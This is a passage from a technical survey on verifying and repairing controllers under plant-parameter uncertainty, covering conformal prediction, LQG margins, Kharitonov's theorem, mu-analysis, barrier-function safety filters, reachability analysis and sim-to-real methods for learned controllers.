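Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can be used without knowing how scores depend on parameters. It relies on the fact that if an engineer draws K + 1 independent settings from the same distribution, the last is no more likely than any other to have the lowest score. The chance that the last setting scores below all K earlier ones is therefore at most 1/(K + 1).

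*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a minimum number of runs. The engineer needs at least (1 − ε)/ε runs to obtain any useful bound that holds with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 999 runs, about a third of the 2,995 that the clean-run formula requires.

The smaller number comes with a weaker guarantee. The conformal probability is an average over everything random, including the 999 runs themselves. Some sets of 999 runs miss the bad settings, and the engineer can't tell whether theirs is one of them. If the score varies continuously, the actual probability that a new run scores at least as high as the lowest of K runs follows a beta distribution. For K = 999, that probability is below 99.9% for about 37% of sets of runs (0.999^999). Reducing that share to 5% takes 2,995 runs, so the two formulas require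 the same number of runs for the same guarantee.

In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) use the method to map a parameter range. In each region, they simulate 100 random settings, fit a simple model of the score to half of them, and measure the model's errors on the other half. For a 95% guarantee, the allowance d is the 49th smallest of those 50 errors. If the model's lowest prediction in the region minus d is positive, they label the region safe. If the highest prediction plus d is negative, they label it unsafe. Otherwise they split the region and repeat the process on each piece.

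For an F-16 pulling its nose up, Fan and colleagues labelled 43.5% of the range safe, 56.1% unsafe and 0.4% unknown. For a lane-keeping controller that had to settle, the figures were 77.2%, 22.0% and 0.8%. In a "safe" region, the specification should hold for at least 95% of draws, so the region can still contain violations. Some "unsafe" regions contain safe settings, because the researchers gave that label to the smallest undecided pieces whenever they found a single violation inside.

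They write that the method can provide the required guarantee with any number of samples, since a poor model only makes d larger. But at 95%, d becomes infinite with fewer than 19 runs for measuring errors. Their table lists only ten simulations per region for the blood-sugar tests. Using half of those to measure errors gives five errors, but the rule requires the sixth smallest. Unless they used more runs than the table shows, the 95% guarantee does not hold for those rows.

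Splitting also complicates the guarantee, because a region is labeled safe partly because its test runs went well, and the average guarantee does not strictly carry over to regions selected this way. Testing the finished map on new random samples would resolve this problem.

### Runs that the search misses

A setting with a clean result may still be unsafe, because the search can miss a failing run. If the search exposes an unsafe setting with probability q, clean results at 2,995 random settings limit the unsafe share to 0.1%/q rather than 0.1%. In the F-16 test at a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a violation in only 4 of 50 attempts. At that rate, q would be 0.08 and the limit 1.25%. In practice nobody knows q, and it is probably lowest where violations are rarest.

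The engineer can avoid the search by drawing the starting state and disturbances at random along with the parameters, and simulating each combination once. The formula then holds exactly, but it bounds the share of failing runs rather than the share of unsafe settings. A controller that fails once in a million runs at every setting would almost certainly pass such a test, although every setting is unsafe under the strict definition. For a machine that will operate for a few hundred hours, the share of failing runs may well be the more useful number.

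### From the simulator to the machine

None of these calculations covers differences between the simulator and the real machine that the parameters cannot reproduce. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that its authors' earlier guarantees no longer hold when the deployed system's runs follow a different distribution from the runs used at design time. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, treat such a difference as normal for simulators and widen their bounds to allow for it.

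Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, shows the size of the correction. If the distance between simulated and real runs is at most 0.01, a failure probability of at most 0.1% in simulation becomes at most 1.1% on the machine. Nearly all of that 1.1% comes from the reality gap, so more simulations would barely reduce it. Lindemann and colleagues warn that the corrected bound can become infinite for large shifts. The correction also needs a limit on the gap, which simulation alone cannot provide. For Harwani and colleagues' self-balancing board, a plausible change in the equations raised the share of unsafe runs to 99%.

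Runs on the real machine avoid the problem, but they are expensive and the same formula applies to them. The learned controller on the InnoCube satellite succeeded in all seven trials in orbit. Even if those trials count as independent draws from the conditions the controller will meet, seven successes rule out only failure probabilities above about 35% at 95% confidence.

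## Proofs that cover a whole range of parameters

An engineer who knows the plant's equations can sometimes prove that a controller works for every parameter value in a range, including the values between simulated runs. The algebra for the cart proved this for every gain from 0.461 to 1.875. Control theory offers similar proofs for larger systems, but most of them need the plant's equations, not just a black-box simulator, and the older ones prove only stability.

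### Gain margins that come with the design

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard controller for linear plants. The engineer puts one price on errors and another on control effort, and the regulator is the controller with the lowest total cost. For a plant with a single state, ẋ = ax + bu (where ẋ is the rate of change of x), the cost is qx² + ru² added up over time. The best command is u = −kx, with

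k = (a + √(a² + b²q/r)) / b.

With an actuator gain of g, the state changes at the rate (a − gbk)x. It decays to zero if g is greater than a/(a + √(a² + b²q/r)). For an unstable plant, a is positive and the square root is larger than a, so this limit is below one half. The result also holds for linear plants with many states. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites as well known that these regulators tolerate any gain from one half upward. The gain has no upper limit because the theory assumes a controller that measures and acts continuously. The cart's controller acts in steps, and its loop becomes unstable at a gain of 2.5.

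The guarantee also assumes that sensors measure every state. When they don't, the engineer adds an estimator, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects it with the available measurements. John Doyle showed in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) that the optimal regulator and the optimal estimator together have no guaranteed margin.

Doyle's example has two states and a sensor that measures only the first:

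ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₂ + g·u.

The regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, and the estimator corrects both estimates by d times the error in its predicted measurement. The engineer's penalty weights and noise assumptions determine f and d. If both are 10 and the controller can measure both states, the loop is stable at every gain above 0.2. With the estimator, it is stable only from about 0.93 to 1.01. The estimator assumes the nominal gain of 1, so its estimates are wrong when the actual gain differs. Any gain above 1 + 1/(fd) makes the loop unstable, so the tolerance for gain increases shrinks toward zero as f and d grow.

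### Four polynomials for a whole family

A linear loop is stable if all the roots of its characteristic polynomial have negative real parts. Uncertain parameters make the polynomial's coefficients uncertain. Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that if each coefficient can lie anywhere in its own interval, independently of the others, it is enough to check four polynomials (provided the highest coefficient cannot be zero). Starting from the constant term, they take the ends of the intervals in these patterns, repeated every four coefficients:

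- low, low, high, high;
- high, high, low, low;
- low, high, high, low;
- high, low, low, high.

If these four polynomials are stable, so is every other polynomial in the family. Ten uncertain coefficients have 1,024 combinations of extreme values, but the engineer still has to check only four polynomials.

The coefficients of a real machine are rarely independent, because a mass or a stiffness usually appears in several of them. One example is s³ + ps² + 2s + p, where p can be anything from 1 to 3. A cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive coefficients is stable when a₂a₁ > a₀. In this example the condition is 2p > p, which always holds. Kharitonov's test treats the coefficients as independent, so it also includes the unstable polynomial with a₂ = 1 and a₀ = 3, and rejects the range even though every p in it gives a stable system. If a range passes, the proof is sound, but it only covers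 stability.

### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, written μ, keeps track of where each parameter enters the loop. Mannchen and Bates, in *Improved Computation of Mixed μ Bounds for Flight Control Law Analysis*, describe how to compute it. The engineer first separates the loop into a known part M and a block Δ that contains the parameter errors, scaled so that each range runs from −1 to 1. At each frequency,

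μ = 1 / (the smallest k for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

where k is the size of the largest error in Δ. The determinant is zero when the loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, no combination of errors in the box makes the loop unstable. For parameter errors alone, the reciprocal of the highest μ is the factor by which the box can grow before it touches the unstable region, so it matches Crespo and colleagues' α when stability is the only requirement.

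Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP. The worst combination may lie anywhere in the box, and the effect of one parameter can depend on all the others. Mannchen and Bates write that methods that converge to the exact value for real parameters could handle a Δ of size about 11 in practice. Engineers therefore compute an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound below 1 proves stability, while a lower bound above 1 proves instability and comes with a combination of parameters that causes it. If 1 lies between the bounds, they don't show whether the system is stable.

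Mannchen and Bates tested the method on the Harrier control law, with five uncertain parameters and an extra entry in Δ for the required stability margin. Standard software left a gap of 0.2147 between the peaks of the two bounds. The lower bound was the weak one, as it often is when real parameters dominate. They cut the gap to 0.0901 by starting an optimiser from the worst parameter combination the software had found. Random starting points gave little improvement.

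The choice of frequencies caused another error. Programs usually compute μ on a frequency grid, but a lightly damped vibration, such as the bending of an aircraft's structure, can produce a very narrow peak in μ. Between 0.01 and 1 radian per second, 50 logarithmically spaced frequencies are about 10% apart, so a peak 1% wide can fit between two of them. When Mannchen and Bates doubled the number of points to 100, the bounds became less accurate because the finer grid did not contain the old points, one of which had been closer to the peak.

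An optimiser then chose the frequency, starting from the 50-point grid. The bounds were 0.86026981 and 0.86026913, so all the uncertainties, including the entry for the required margin, could grow by about 16% before the loop failed the test. The search could have missed another narrow peak, so the result is strictly a proof only at the frequency the optimiser found.

Roos and Biannic (2012), in *Application of μ-Analysis Techniques to Clearance*, applied an enhanced version of μ-analysis to the stability criteria of flight clearance. The method computes a region in which a linear model is guaranteed to be stable. It could analyze very complex models of flexible aircraft that grid-based and random tests could not fully handle, with reasonable computing times and little conservatism.

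The hardest part of μ-analysis may be writing the model in the required form. In *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*, Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen inserted each uncertain parameter into the aircraft's block diagram and linearised the result at one flight condition. This approach requires detailed knowledge of the model and does not easily extend to a range of speeds or angles of attack. For small inputs, the linear model matched the full simulation well at the nominal parameters and somewhat less well at random ones. But the computation scales better than testing every combination of extreme parameter values. With 100 frequencies, μ-analysis was faster once Δ was larger than 8.

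### Gain margins for safety limits

None of these proofs keeps the cart out of the wall. For that, the engineer can use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive on the safe side of a limit and zero at the limit itself. The controller must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not approach at all. A safety filter applies this rule to an existing controller by changing each command as little as possible.

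Lyu and colleagues asked whether such controllers inherit the regulator's tolerance for gain errors. In general they do not, as two one-line plants show. Both have to keep x at or above 0:

| | Plant | Controller | Rate of change at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ẋ = −11.1x − 1 + g·u | u = 10.1x + 1 | g − 1 |
| Second | ẋ = 9.1x + 1 + g·u | u = −10.1x − 1 | 1 − g |

At the nominal gain, both loops reduce to ẋ = −x, so x shrinks towards 0 and never passes it. The first plant crosses the limit if the gain falls at all, and the second crosses it if the gain rises at all. Both loops stay stable for gain errors of up to 9% in either direction, but their smallest violating deviation is zero.

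The tolerance depends on which way the plant would move at the limit if it received no command. If it would move towards the unsafe side, the ordinary safety filter tolerates any increase in gain but might not tolerate any decrease. If it would move away from the unsafe side and the existing controller pushes it towards the limit, the filter tolerates gains from one half to 1. Lyu and colleagues also derive a stronger filter that stays safe at every gain from one half upward without needing to know which way the plant would move, but it requires larger commands. In the first example, the stronger filter makes x grow without bound at all of those gains, although the controller's task was to bring x to 0.

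In *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) vary only the gain κ on the filter's correction, for a linear plant with one linear limit. A correction of full strength or more (κ ≥ 1) preserves safety, while a weaker one violates the barrier condition whenever the filter is active. But too strong a correction can make the loop unstable. In their model of a mid-size aircraft with a limit on its roll rate, the loop was stable at every positive gain while the filter was inactive, but lost stability above κ = 1.018 while the filter was active. Only corrections between 100% and 101.8% of full strength were therefore certain to be both safe and stable. Redesigning the underlying controller raised the upper limit on κ to 16.58.

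A proof can cover a whole interval of κ by checking only its two ends. It requires one energy-like function, V = xᵀPx, that decreases along every motion at both ends. Because the equations depend linearly on κ, the rate of change of V at any value in between is a weighted average of its rates at the two ends, so it is also negative. Because the same V must work at both ends, the method can miss values of κ that are stable. In a two-state example, it proved stability up to κ = 1.196, while the true limit was 1.294.

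A safety filter is nonlinear, so the classical gain and phase margins that flight clearance requires do not apply to it directly. In *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) therefore look for linear controllers that satisfy the barrier conditions without a filter. They keep the loop's sensitivity, the factor by which feedback can amplify a disturbance at the plant's input, below a bound γ. For a single command channel, this guarantees an upper gain margin of at least γ/(γ − 1) and a phase margin of at least 2·arcsin(1/(2γ)). With γ = 2, the guaranteed margins are a factor of 2 and about 29 degrees.

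These are again stability margins. A barrier condition holds at every state only if certain combinations of the controller's gains have exact values, so a change in an actuator's gain generally violates the condition at some state. The method also requires a known linear plant, linear limits and actuators that never reach their maximum.

### Enclosing every possible run

Neural-network controllers are too nonlinear for most of these methods, but reachability analysis can handle them. It starts from a box of states and parameters and computes an enclosure, a set that contains every state the system could reach in the next step. It then repeats the computation from each new enclosure. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, every run that starts in the original box is safe for all the steps computed.

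Suppose the cart starts anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and its gain g is anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7. The multiplier 1 − 0.8g then lies between −0.36 and 0.6. After one step the cart is between −0.432 and 0.72, so it does not reach the wall at −0.5. Each further step shrinks this interval to 60% of its size, so at step 5 it runs from −0.056 to 0.093, which meets the deadline. These five calculations prove that the cart meets the specification for every starting position and gain in these ranges.

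This works so well because the algebra combines the position and the command into one multiplier. A program that encloses the controller and the plant separately loses the connection between position and command. Even with the gain fixed at 1, it must include the case where a cart at 1.2 receives the command meant for a cart at 0.8. The enclosure therefore grows to 1.8 times its width at every step, although the real range of positions shrinks to a fifth.

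| Step | Actual positions | Enclosure from one box | Enclosures from ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.24 | −0.16 to 0.56 | 0.128 to 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.032 to 0.048 | −0.608 to 0.688 | −0.032 to 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.006 to 0.010 | −1.158 to 1.174 | −0.110 to 0.126 |

At step 2 the single box already extends past the wall, so the program cannot prove that the cart is safe, even though it is. Splitting the starting range into ten slices helps because the mismatch between position and command is at most a tenth as large in each slice. With ten slices, the program can prove that the cart misses the wall during the first five steps, and with 38 it can also prove that the cart meets the deadline at step 5. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and 38 slices along each of four axes make about 2 million boxes.

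Better programs track some of the connections between variables, but they still have to fit simple shapes around curved sets, and the excess space accumulates from step to step. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured it on a simulated rover steered by a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The rover's position estimate could be wrong by up to 0.5 m along each axis and its heading estimate by up to 0.1 radians. The enclosure tool NNV 2.0 split the set of collision states into 100 slices by heading and traced them backwards in time. The set of starting states it could not prove safe was still 1.9 times as large as the set found by the paper's own method for a half-second run, and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run.

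### Working backwards on a grid

Lin and colleagues avoid the wrapping effect by giving each point on a grid of states a value V, the smallest distance from failure that the worst possible errors can bring about. At the end of the run, V is simply the current distance l(x). The computation then works backwards in short time steps:

V(x, t) = the lower of l(x) and the lowest V that any permitted error can lead to one step later.

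States with a positive V are safe. The method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, is normally used to find the best possible controller, but Lin and colleagues keep the controller fixed and let only the disturbances and the errors in the estimated state vary.

The first case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s along a runway 20 m wide, using a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. The model has three state variables and a grid of about a million points, and each computation took at most two seconds. From its starting position, the aircraft was safe for 20 seconds against any estimation errors within bounds that covered 99.68% of those observed on test images. With bounds covering 99.7%, it was no longer safe, but changing the controller's gains made it safe again.

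The second case is a lunar rover driving in the dark, with position errors that grow over time. Its grid has 100 million points across three state dimensions and one time dimension. Lin and colleagues bounded the rover's steering commands with α,β-CROWN, a program that proves limits on a neural network's output over a box of inputs. That took about 30 minutes, and computing the values took another 20 seconds. They also simulated 10,000 runs from every grid state, with random errors and the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate. These runs missed many of the unsafe states, because independent random errors rarely push the rover in the same harmful direction for seconds at a time.

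The method requires the equations of motion and a limit on every error. For the taxiing aircraft, the limits come from images made in a flight simulator, so larger errors on a real runway would void the guarantee. The grid values are also numerical approximations, so a strict proof would need a bound on their error.

An analyst can model an unknown mass or gain as a disturbance that can change at any moment. This keeps the grid small, but the result may be too pessimistic if the parameter is constant. Modeling the parameter as an unknown constant adds a dimension to the grid. With two such parameters, the taxiing grid would grow from about 1 million points to 10.5 billion.

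### Certificates for a pendulum

To build a certificate, the engineer looks for a function V(x) and a level ρ such that whenever V is at most ρ, it is still at most ρ one step later. A run that starts in the region where V is at most ρ therefore never leaves it. The engineer has to prove only a single step instead of following runs through time, so no surplus builds up.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train the controller and V together. During training, they search for states that break the condition and add them to the training data. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove the condition over the whole region. Where its bound is too loose, it splits the problem into smaller parts.

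They tested the method on a simulated half-metre pendulum with limited torque and a small neural-network controller. In the first test, a disturbance of up to 10% of the maximum torque acted on the pendulum, and the proof also had to bound the resulting motion. In the second, the actuator gain could take any value from 0.75 to 1.25 and change at every step. The table gives the certified area of starting angles and speeds, in rad·rad/s, with the total computing time in brackets.

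| Method | Disturbance | Gain error of ±25% |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 (2 seconds) | 0.80 (2 seconds) |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 (9 minutes) | 6.0 (21 minutes) |
| Training V only | 10.8 (36 minutes) | 7.1 (106 minutes) |
| Training V and controller | 12.5 (32 minutes) | 8.1 (115 minutes) |

The certified region was up to 78 times as large as the matrix-inequality method's in the disturbance test, but only about 10 times as large with an uncertain gain. Most of the improvement came from the proof technique, because α,β-CROWN certified 51 times the area in the disturbance test with the same controller and V. The matrix-inequality method replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the torque limit with rough bounds, while α,β-CROWN works on the equations themselves. In the same test, the search for counterexamples found none up to an area of 13.1, so a tighter proof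 for the trained V could probably add little to the certified area of 12.5.

The proof needs the pendulum's exact equations, mass, length and damping, and a limit on the gain error. Errors in any other parameter would have to be added to the conditions. Junnarkar and colleagues prove the result only for a model that advances in steps of a hundredth of a second, not for continuous motion.

### Bounding the model error directly

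All of these methods need someone to name the uncertain quantities. A simulation-gap function instead bounds the whole difference between a simple model f and a more detailed simulator f̂, for each state x and command u:

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u).

The engineer can then design a controller for the simple model plus an unknown disturbance of up to γ. The bound also covers effects nobody has thought of, such as the springs in Cha and colleagues' test. For a delay like the cart's, however, the engineer still has to add the earlier reading to x.

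Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, run the model and the simulator for one step from a dense set of states and commands. They train a neural network to stay above every observed difference between the two results, and add an allowance for the points in between. The allowance requires Lipschitz constants for both the network and the difference. They estimate the constant for the difference from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

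In one test with a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, a controller designed for the simple model alone drove the robot into an obstacle, while one that allowed for the gap guided it to the target. Data collection and training took about a day and a half. However, the bound is loose. The network's output was at most 0.11 m on the sampled points, and the allowance from the paper's formula adds about 0.2 m, so the total is roughly the 0.3 m that the robot can travel along one axis in a single step.

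*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* extends the idea to simulators with random noise. A simulated TurtleBot robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs with a controller from an earlier version that ignored the noise, and in none with the new controller. The paper's 95.95% guarantee applies only to the average path, not to each run. With the stated variance bounds and 1,000 repetitions, the paper's formula gives about 57% rather than 95.95%, so at least one of the printed values may be a misprint.

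Both papers compare a model with a simulator and leave measurements on real machines to future work. The TurtleBot data took 8.7 hours to collect in simulation, with 1,000 repetitions for every sampled state and command. To collect the same data, a real robot would have to return to each starting state 1,000 times for every command.

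## What engineers do with an unsafe region

An engineer whose sweep finds violations has to change the controller or limit how the machine operates. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the violations to retrain the controller or to build a monitor that detects when the machine drifts into the unsafe region, but they test neither. The evidence for these approaches comes from other studies, and few of them sweep the plant parameters again after the repair.

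A second sweep is necessary because a change that makes one setting safe can make another unsafe. Suppose the engineer wants the cart to cope with weaker motors and strengthens its command from −0.8x to −0.93x. The range of safe gains shifts from 0.461–1.875 to about 0.397–1.613. The smallest violating deviation improves from 0.54 to 0.60, but gains between 1.613 and 1.875, which used to be safe, now send the cart through the wall. The highest safe gain is about four times the lowest at any command strength, so this kind of retuning moves the safe range without increasing that ratio.

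### Retuning against the worst corners

Schenk, Ducard and Onder (2026), in *Linear Stability Analysis of an INDI Pitch-Rate Controller under Model Mismatch*, retuned the pitch controller of a small uncrewed tilt-rotor aircraft, which takes off vertically and then flies on its wings. The controller relies on an assumed value for how strongly the control surfaces turn the aircraft, called the control effectiveness. Schenk and colleagues let actuator lag, control effectiveness and inertia each be 25% above or below nominal, which gives eight corners. They then searched a grid of six controller settings for the tuning with the best result at its worst corner, where the result is

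0.5 × (gain margin) + 0.5 × (phase margin).

The chosen tuning has gain margins above about 30 dB and phase margins near 60 degrees at all eight corners. Schenk and colleagues note that it is the best tuning for those corners and "not a formal optimum over the full interior". On the Harrier, some of the worst parameter combinations lay in the interior. The evidence for the tuning comes from the same eight corners the search used to choose it. Checking the interior would have taken little computation, since each stability map in the paper already covers about 3.4 million grid points.

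The extra margin makes the aircraft respond much more slowly. The robust tuning cuts the main controller gain to 2% of its original value, and the aircraft takes about 2.5 seconds to settle after a pitch command. With a second tuning, designed for speed and for errors of only 10%, it settles within about 0.1 seconds, although the model leaves out sampling delay and the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. The search for the robust tuning was based only on stability margins, so it could not account for a deadline. If the specification required the aircraft to settle within one second, the robust tuning would fail even at the nominal parameters. Schenk and colleagues recommend the robust tuning only as a fallback, for early flight tests or after a suspected loss of control effectiveness.

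An engineer can avoid this problem by designing for the specification from the start. In *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets*, Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2024) look for a controller together with the largest disturbances under which it still meets an STL specification. Their algorithm tries smaller and smaller disturbance limits. For each limit, it uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to find the states from which the controller can meet the specification despite the worst disturbance within that limit.

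In one example, an underwater vehicle must be in a target area between seconds 7 and 8. One route goes deeper into the area and leaves more time to spare, so it has better ordinary scores. But on that route, more of the vehicle's surface is exposed to a current that pushes it towards a rock. Another route has lower scores but tolerates a stronger current. The method needs the equations of motion, and it covers outside disturbances but not wrong plant parameters.

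### Retraining on varied dynamics

For learned controllers, the usual remedy is domain randomisation. The training program draws new plant parameters for each simulated run from ranges the engineer sets, and adjusts the controller to earn a high average reward across the runs. Adversarial training instead finds conditions in which the controller performs badly and trains it on those. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two versions. EPOpt focuses training on the simulators in which the controller does worst, while robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second network to apply destabilising forces.

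Both versions still need a good model. According to the same survey, randomisation alone was not enough to transfer a walking controller to a real four-legged robot. Researchers first had to improve the actuator model, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty. The simulated humanoids that fell or stalled when Cha and colleagues added unfamiliar joint springs had a similar problem.

Averaging is also risky when the aim is safety. Suppose a controller may incur a safety penalty of at most 10 per run, and training covers ten parameter settings. If the penalty is 5 at nine of them and 50 at the tenth, the average is 9.5 and the controller passes. But if the real machine resembles the tenth setting, the penalty will be about five times the limit.

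As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, observed such a failure on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot. Controllers trained with ordinary domain randomisation kept to the cost limit in simulation and clearly broke it on both machines. The paper's own method makes training more pessimistic. At each step it predicts the next state with several simulators that have different parameters, and raises the cost where they disagree:

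training cost = cost + λ × (variance of the predicted next states).

The controller therefore learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends heavily on the unknown parameters. It stayed within the limit over five trials with the car and ten with the robot. It also met the limit in all six tests on altered simulators, while ordinary randomisation failed all six.

As and colleagues prove that the method is safe if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the reality gap. Simulation alone cannot show that this condition holds, because the right λ depends on the real machine. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, they may agree on a wrong prediction, which makes the penalty small. The limit applies to the average cost, so a controller can meet it even if some individual runs would count as violations under the strict definition. The two real machines are only two points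 in the parameter space, and the paper does not map the safe region around them.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build the second test into training. They start from a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller provably works on a linear model, and train a network there. They then run a random test for failures. If any runs fail, they add them to the training set, resume training, and restart the test from scratch. Once a controller passes, the program enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process. If it can't find a controller that passes on the larger region, it returns to the last controller that passed.

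The final region was 6.14 times as large as the provable one for a pole on a cart and 224 times as large for a drone. Curcio and colleagues compared the resulting controller with four other learned controllers, all trained with domain randomisation. The table gives the share of simulated runs that broke a safety limit.

| Training method | Cart, small region | Cart, large region | Drone, small region | Drone, large region |
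|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fed back into training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reward | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| Reward that favours stability | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| Learned correction to a linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

The zeros mean a failure probability of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. The 99% applies to a single test, not to repeated testing of new versions until one passes. The regions consist of starting states, with sensor and actuator noise in one variant, so the table doesn't show how far the mass or motor strength could change.

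The controllers from the first stage of training passed the random test on the small region, but both drone versions failed in a more detailed simulator, and the cart version trained without noise could not keep the pole up. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is a sign that a controller is ready for use.

Some studies sweep physical parameters after retraining but measure something other than safety. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the average reward at each setting. Its controllers did at least as well as the others at almost every setting, but on a pendulum task their reward dropped when the cart was much heavier than nominal. *TCRL* (2026) measures a safety cost under attack, but its adversary alters the states the controller observes and leaves the plant unchanged.

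### Repairs that keep what already worked

Retraining a network on its failures can make it worse at what it already did well, because the same weights determine its behaviour everywhere. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, measured both the improvement and the harm. They divided the possible starting states of two simulated systems into small regions. They used 2,000 regions for an underwater vehicle that must keep within a range of distances from a pipe, and 900 for a car that must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed for the next. A verification program identified the regions in which every start provably succeeds.

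The repair algorithm takes one failing region at a time and makes small random changes to the network's weights, looking for a high value of

(average score of the failing starts) + λ × (average logarithm of the scores in protected regions).

The logarithm falls steeply as a score approaches zero, so the search avoids changes that bring a protected region close to failure. It also rejects any change that makes a sampled starting point in a protected region fail. When the search ends, the verification program checks every region again.

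The algorithm repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for the car, and every region that had previously passed verification passed again. The evidence for the repaired regions is weaker than for the verified ones, because a region counts as repaired if all its sampled starts succeed, even without a proof.

On the car, a reinforcement-learning method repaired 23.9% of the failing regions, slightly more than Lu and colleagues' algorithm, but it made 89.1% of the verified regions fail. Two methods that imitate a predictive controller repaired less than 7% of the failing regions and also broke about 90% of the verified ones. On the underwater vehicle, the same two methods broke no verified regions, so this side effect depends heavily on the task.

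Protecting verified regions slows the repair. For the underwater vehicle, the repair took 26 minutes with the safeguards and 27 seconds without them, but the faster version broke 9 verified regions. For the car, it took 6 minutes with the safeguards and 15 seconds without them, but the faster version broke 29. The computing time also grows with the square of the number of regions.

These are regions of starting states for a fixed plant, not regions of plant parameters. In principle, an engineer could treat an unknown gain as an extra state that never changes and protect the safe cells of a parameter sweep in the same way. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and each extra parameter would multiply the number of regions.

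### Estimating the parameters during operation

A controller that has to work for every possible mass may be slow, or may not exist. Engineers can instead have the controller estimate the mass as it runs. The controller in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of guesses about the unknown parameters. After each step, it compares the machine's actual movement with the movement predicted from each guess, and shifts the guesses towards values that fit better.

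The controller plans by simulating many command sequences. For a 90% safety target, it simulates each one under ten sampled guesses and accepts it as safe only if all ten runs avoid the unsafe area. It also keeps a backup plan chosen purely for safety and switches to it when the preferred plan fails this check.

In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle without exceeding a height limit, with its mass and inertia each up to 50% above or below their nominal values.

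| Controller | Safe runs out of 100 | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes nominal parameters | 10 | 0.16 |
| Allows for the whole range, no learning | 74 | 0.41 |
| Learns the parameters | 100 | 0.17 |
| Knows the true parameters | 100 | 0.15 |

The second controller often crashed because it could not stabilise the drone while allowing for such a wide range. Learning solved this by narrowing the range during flight. The backup plan contributed less in this test, since 97 of 100 runs were safe without it. When the drone could detect the height limits only from within 40 cm, the backup plan raised the number of safe runs from 86 to 95.

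The 100 runs used random parameter values from the whole range, so they were effectively a sweep of the finished controller. None failed, which puts the failure probability below about 3% at 95% confidence. A sweep of a learning controller also has to cover the learning period, when its estimates are least accurate, and ideally some bad initial estimates.

Vahs and colleagues also flew a real 41 g drone with a 23 g weight hanging from a cable whose length was not given to the controller. The drone hit no obstacles, and as the controller's estimate of the length improved, the drone began to take shortcuts under one obstacle and over another. When the model left out the damping of the swinging weight, the smaller swings led the controller to overestimate the cable's length, and the drone never took the shortcuts. This error made the drone more cautious, but leaving out a different effect could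 make it overconfident. The safety probability holds only if the controller's guesses represent the true uncertainty, and a limited number of guesses and a simplified model cannot ensure that.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) takes a previously trained controller and continues training it on the changed plant. The controller stayed within its safety limits throughout training on simulated robots with altered physical parameters.

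### Operating limits and monitors

The engineer can also leave the controller unchanged and rule out the conditions in which it fails, as Weiser recommended for gusts on the DLR aircraft. If the cart always starts between 0 and 0.8, the range of safe gains widens from 0.461–1.875 to about 0.425–2.031. Such a limit only removes possible runs, so it cannot cause a new violation of the same specification. Earlier results remain valid without another sweep, but the machine can operate in fewer conditions.

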